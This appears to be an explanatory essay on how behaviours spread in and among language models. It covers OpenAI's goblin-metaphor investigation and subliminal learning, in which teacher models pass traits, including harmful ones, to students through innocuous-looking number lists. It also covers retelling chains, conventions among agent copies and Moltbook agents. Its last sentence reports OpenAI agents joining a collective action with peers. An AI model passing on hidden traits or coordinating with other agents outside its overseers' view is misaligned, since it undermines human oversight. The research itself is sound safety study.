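OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's investigation into its models' increasing use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The rise was larger with GPT-5.4.

At the time, ChatGPT's users could choose a personality for it. One of these, "Nerdy", added a prompt that told the model to be playful and enthusiastic. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality:

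(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

This is only a comparison. People who chose a nerdy personality may also have asked more questions about fantasy games, and the prompt alone might have been enough to produce the goblin references.

OpenAI's staff then looked at the training, which included a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. They compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to be higher for the outputs with creatures. Because the compared outputs came from the same task, the difference can't be explained by creatures appearing more often in high-scoring tasks. But the outputs with creatures may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the output would have tested whether the word itself raised the reward.

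The training software applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI found that during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, a rise from 1% to 5% of outputs with the prompt might accompany a rise from 0.02% to 0.1% without it. One explanation is that the same weights produce both kinds of output, so a change that favours goblins in one can favour them in the other. OpenAI also suspects a feedback loop, in which developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for later training, a habit in those outputs becomes more common, and more of the next outputs available for reuse contain it. When staff searched the examples used to train GPT-5.5, they found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

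OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. This intervention is good evidence that the Nerdy prompt was a triggering cause of many of the mentions. It is much weaker evidence about the structuring cause, which lies in the training. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. As a stopgap, staff added an instruction to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as telling the model never to talk about these creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

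GPT-5.5's goblins are what we would expect if the habit spread through reused outputs, although OpenAI already knew about them when it proposed this explanation. A proper test would be to train four copies of a model, one for each combination of including or omitting the reward and the reused outputs. OpenAI gives no figures for the effect of its changes to training. Since it made both changes together, we could not tell which of them mattered even if the habit disappeared completely.

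OpenAI identifies what spreads (words in particular outputs and training examples) and describes a plausible mechanism. It does not measure how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from reuse, or explain why the reward favoured creatures. The account loses nothing by leaving out beliefs and desires, because supposing that the model was fond of goblins would not have led anyone to discover the reward's role.

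### A preference passed on through numbers

Anyone who reads GPT-5.5's training examples can see the goblins in them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can also pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded any output not in a strict numerical format, then trained the original model, without the instruction about owls, on the remaining lists. This "student" became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

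For comparison, the researchers trained another student on numbers that the same model wrote without any instruction about owls. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The two groups of students differed only in whether their teacher had a favourite, so this is strong evidence that the teacher's trait caused the student's.

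Harmful traits can spread in the same way. One teacher model had learned to write insecure code and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Its students gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. Traits also spread through computer code and written reasoning about maths problems.

The evidence suggests that the effect did not come from hints about owls that the filter missed. Cloud and colleagues looked for such hints in the numbers and had language models look too, but found none. Better evidence came from changing the student. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. A hint that any reader could understand should have affected both. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because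 OpenAI had developed both from the same partly trained model. The version published in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore limits the effect to teachers and students whose base models are the same or "behaviourally matched".

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a teacher and a student start with the same weights, one small enough training step towards imitating the teacher's outputs does not move the student's weights away from the teacher's. This holds for any inputs.

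The simplest case shows why. Let d be the list of small changes to the weights that turned the original model into the teacher. These changes alter the teacher's outputs by about Jd, where J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. The student has not had these changes, so Jd is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. If training reduces the square of this gap, one step changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number. To compare the direction of this step with the direction of the teacher, we multiply the two lists of changes entry by entry and add up the results:

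d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

A negative result would mean that the student had moved away from the teacher, but a square can't be negative.

An invented network with only two weights, a and b, shows how training on one topic can change a model's output on another. Its output about numbers is a + b, and its output about owls is b. The teacher and the student both start with a = 0 and b = 0, then someone raises the teacher's b to 1. The teacher's output about numbers is now 1, while the student's is still 0. Training the student to match the teacher's output about numbers raises both of the student's weights, say to 0.1. Its output about owls therefore also rises from 0 to 0.1, although nobody trained it on owls.

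Now suppose the student had started with a = 2 and b = 0. Its output about numbers would be 2, which is too high, so the same training would lower both weights by 0.1. Its output about owls would fall to −0.1. As before, training would move the student's output about numbers closer to the teacher's, but it would move its output about owls further away.

The theorem covers only one small training step, whereas real training takes many. It also does not guarantee that the student acquires any particular trait. If the output about owls depended on a third weight that had no effect on numbers, training on numbers would not change that weight. We therefore need experiments to find out which traits spread and how strongly. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a small student network to imitate another that could recognise handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits too,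 although it was not trained on any digits or on the outputs that the teacher used to classify them.

### What carries the preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, used interventions to look for the mechanism of subliminal learning in two small models. They computed a direction by averaging the difference between a model's activations with and without an instruction such as "You love cats". When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the direction to a teacher that had no instruction, the students did acquire the preference. Training had also shifted the student's activations in much the same direction, and undoing that shift removed over half of the student's preference.

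This account also predicts which traits will spread. For each of 16 animals, the researchers added the animal's direction to the original model and measured how often the model named that animal. The more often the original model named an animal, the more often a trained student named it, with a correlation of 0.75. Adding the directions for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the original model, and no student acquired a preference for those animals.

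Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues concluded that it requires an adaptive optimiser, a training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each weight. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) links the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect in a small model without either, so neither can be necessary.

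Tang and colleagues also found that teacher and student do not need to share a starting point, although sharing one makes a very large difference. They trained thousands of students with various settings and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
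| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different families | 14% | 2.5 points |

The medians exclude every student that failed to beat the controls, so they understate how much stronger the effect is within one model. These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers only what a shared starting point guarantees, but they are evidence against the claim that the effect occurs only between matched models.

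Part of the signal is quite simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often a teacher began its lists with each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random in those proportions. The new lists kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect. Those experiments used models trained to follow instructions, so the order of the numbers may matter more in some models than in others.

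### Whether the student copies the teacher

We can test subliminal learning against Sperber's three conditions for true replication. This extends his test, which he wrote about people, to a use the experiments were not designed for.

The control students are good evidence that the teacher's preference causes the student's, and the two preferences are alike because both are for the same animal. It is less clear whether the information that makes them alike comes from the teacher, as his third condition requires. A student can't have learned what an owl is from lists of numbers. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a student asked about its favourite animal replies "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", a pun it must have learned in earlier training.

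The numbers can determine which animal the student comes to prefer. Picking one of 16 equally likely animals takes only four bits of information, since 2⁴ = 16. Similarly, two people who own the same edition of a book can refer each other to passages by sending page numbers. The page number contains none of the text, but it determines which page the other person reads, and someone with a different edition would find the wrong passage.

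The numbers do seem to contain information about which animal to prefer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovers the teacher's instruction from its output. The method works even on data that had very little effect on students, such as those based on Llama 3, so the data evidently contained information that those students did not learn.

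A further experiment by Blank and colleagues is the best evidence of copying. They added random directions, which did not correspond to any recognisable trait, to the teacher's activations. Students trained on the resulting output still learned those directions. Unlike a person who hears a laugh and already knows how to laugh, a student has no existing tendency towards a randomly chosen direction, so it copies the direction in Sperber's sense. When a student learns a love of owls, it copies the choice of animal, but the rest comes from its existing tendencies.

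Subliminal learning meets the criteria for a causal account of spread better than the goblin case does. Researchers have identified what passes from teacher to student, intervened on it in both the teacher and the student, and predicted which traits will spread. They say the student "prefers" owls, meaning only that it names them often, so the account doesn't depend on whether a model can really prefer anything.

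### Retelling by models

In subliminal learning, one model's outputs change another's weights. Models can also influence each other with their weights fixed, when one model's output becomes another's input. In an early experiment of this kind, published in 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield had a model retell a story, then retell its own version, and so on. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) reports that these chains showed biases like those of people, such as keeping gender stereotypes and favouring negative information and threats. Those were 2023 models, and later ones may well have different biases.

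Perez and colleagues ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps each, using six models and 20 starting texts. They asked the models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it, and measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the results were. To look for attractors, they fitted a line relating a property of the last text to the same property of the first:

final value = I + s × initial value

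If we applied the same rule repeatedly, the value would settle at I / (1 − s), called the position of the attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. Suppose that, for length, I is 300 characters and s is 0.4. After 50 steps, a text of 1,000 characters would have 300 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 700, and one of 200 would have 380. The gap between them shrinks from 800 to 320 as both move towards 300 / 0.6 = 500. The slope s is therefore the share of the original difference that remains after 50 steps.

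Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and texts quickly became almost free of it however toxic they were at first. Attraction was also stronger when the models had more freedom, as when they continued a text instead of rephrasing it. Results after one step were often a poor predictor of later results. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

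Because the chains had no contact, the politeness that their last texts share must come from the models and their instructions, not from one chain influencing another. The differences that remain between chains with different starting texts show what a text inherits from its predecessors. Each text has exactly one successor, so this design also measures how models change a text separately from how often they pass it on. The design yields predictions too. Perez and colleagues estimated the attractors from the first ten steps and judged by eye that these estimates agreed well with the texts after 50.

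The design provides little evidence about the mechanism inside the models. Comparing two models with versions of them that had less training showed that the later training moved some attractors, for example towards shorter texts. This is some evidence about where attractors come from, but it does not explain how the model changes a particular sentence.

### Conventions among copies of one model

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups in which any agent could be paired with any other. A typical experiment had 24 agents, all copies of one model. A program repeatedly paired two agents at random and had each choose one of ten letters. Both gained points if they chose the same letter and lost points if they did not. Each agent's prompt listed its last five rounds but did not mention that it belonged to a group.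 With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter within about 15 rounds.

When agents are copies of the same model, their unanimity is poor evidence that they influenced each other. If each agent had a 95% chance of choosing the letter A, all 24 would choose it about 29% of the time (0.95²⁴) without any contact. Ashery and colleagues found such a preference. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, which agents also overwhelmingly chose in the first round, before they had any record of other agents' choices.

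With these first choices as a control, we can tell that the agents influenced each other. With ten letters that did not include A, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference in their first round, yet the group still reached agreement. If 24 agents each picked one of ten letters at random, without contact, the chance of them all agreeing would be 10 × (1/10)²⁴, or one in 10²³. Different groups also settled on different letters, which we would not expect if the model's training alone decided the outcome.

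Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when agents' first choices showed no preference. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias emerging from agents without individual bias, and trace it to how agents respond to their records. In an experiment with only the letters M and Q, an agent whose record showed M against Q and then Q against M chose M 84.8% of the time. With the two letters swapped throughout the record, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

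But this asymmetry is a bias of the individual agent, and a researcher could find it by giving a single agent an invented record. The first-round control only detects a model's preference before it has seen any record, so it misses biases in how the model reacts to one. The agents' contact creates the mixed records, and their shared weights determine which letter the agents choose in response. To separate the effects of contact from those of the weights, researchers need to test isolated agents with a full range of records, including empty ones.

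Ashery and colleagues also intervened on groups that had already agreed, by adding agents that always chose the other letter. Once there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched. It took more of them to overturn a letter that usually won than one that usually lost. This is a good test of the account because the researchers had measured each letter's strength in separate runs. The letters in the agents' records and the probabilities of their responses are enough to explain the result, without saying that the agents believed in a convention.

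### What the agents on Moltbook originated

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, a program that people install on their own computers. The program wakes the agent at regular intervals to fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook and follow it. Within days of the site's opening, agents were claiming to be conscious, writing manifestos against humanity and founding "Crustafarianism", a religion about crustaceans. Many people took this as evidence that the agents had developed their own culture.

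An idea has spread among agents only if they took it up because they read it in other agents' posts. Agents on Moltbook may post the same idea for other reasons. An owner can tell an agent what to post, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners also write the files that set its personality, interests and posting rules. Moltbook's instructions may suggest a topic, or the models may all have learned from the same science fiction. For a while, a security flaw also let people post as any agent they liked.

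Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human prompting from the agents' own activity by how regularly each agent posted. The measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts, divided by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours give 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours give about 1.1. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this standard, 54.8% were under human influence, and the rest were unclear.

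An agent can wake regularly without posting regularly, however. Suppose it wakes every four hours and, with no human involved, posts on a random fifth of those occasions. Its long-run score will be √(1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.89, so Li would not count it as autonomous. It would have to post on more than three quarters of the times it woke to score below 0.5. If it posted in bursts, whenever the site had something on its usual topics, it could easily score above 1. Conversely, as Li acknowledges, a person could prompt an agent on a regular schedule.

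Li mainly checked the method against a shutdown of the site, after which a person had to log each agent in again. Irregular agents made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, which Li takes as confirmation that agents under human influence returned first. But Li also reports that the share of regular agents jumped in the days after the restart, and attributes this to autonomous agents resuming before human operators did. If either order is compatible with the method, the shutdown does little to confirm it. Li also had no posts known to be prompted or unprompted to check the results against.

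The best-known finding is that none of six themes that attracted wide attention began with a clearly autonomous agent. However, Li could classify the timing of only four of the agents that posted first. Since 15.3% of classified agents counted as autonomous, four chosen at random would include no autonomous agents about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 51%). The finding is therefore consistent with human prompting but very weak evidence for it. Li has a much stronger case for one theme, the agents' habit of writing about "my human", because Moltbook's own instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

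Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found more evidence that these instructions matter. They collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days and identified six changes to the instruction files from archived copies. New limits on posting altered the agents' behaviour at once, and a redesign of the agents' wake-up routine halved the number of daily posts. Advice such as upvoting good posts had little effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step in that routine. All the agents fetched the same files, so there was no untreated group for comparison, but several abrupt shifts coincided with changes to the files and are hard to attribute to chance. Because the files are shared, thousands of agents can also start doing the same thing without copying one another.

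Owners are another source of differences among agents. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on Twitter (now X), using 43 features such as topics, sentiment and sentence length. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled other people. This held even for agents without a public biography, which Luo and colleagues take as evidence that the resemblance does not come only from deliberate instructions. But owners' instruction files are private, so an agent without a biography may still have had detailed instructions. Luo and colleagues also say that the agents can't have influenced the owners, because the owners' posts came first. Yet they collected each owner's most recent posts, including any written after the agent joined Moltbook. It is still much more likely that owners influenced their agents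 than the reverse, though the data do not rule out the reverse.

Some evidence suggests that agents influence one another. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that discussions with hostile early posts had more conflict in later replies. It describes this as contagion, but some topics may instead provoke hostility in every agent that writes about them. The early posts would then predict the later conflict without causing it.

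Researchers could test whether Moltbook's agents copy one another by running private versions of the site with the same agents, files and topics, and removing the early hostile posts from half of them. They could do the same with the first post about Crustafarianism. If the religion appeared just as often without that post, its spread would owe more to what the agents had in common than to the post. So far, studies of Moltbook have identified what might spread and several ways it could, but they have not separated copying from common causes.

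Most of these accounts explain how behaviour spreads without citing the agents' beliefs. By contrast, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote that many of OpenAI's agents joined a collective action because they believed it would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.
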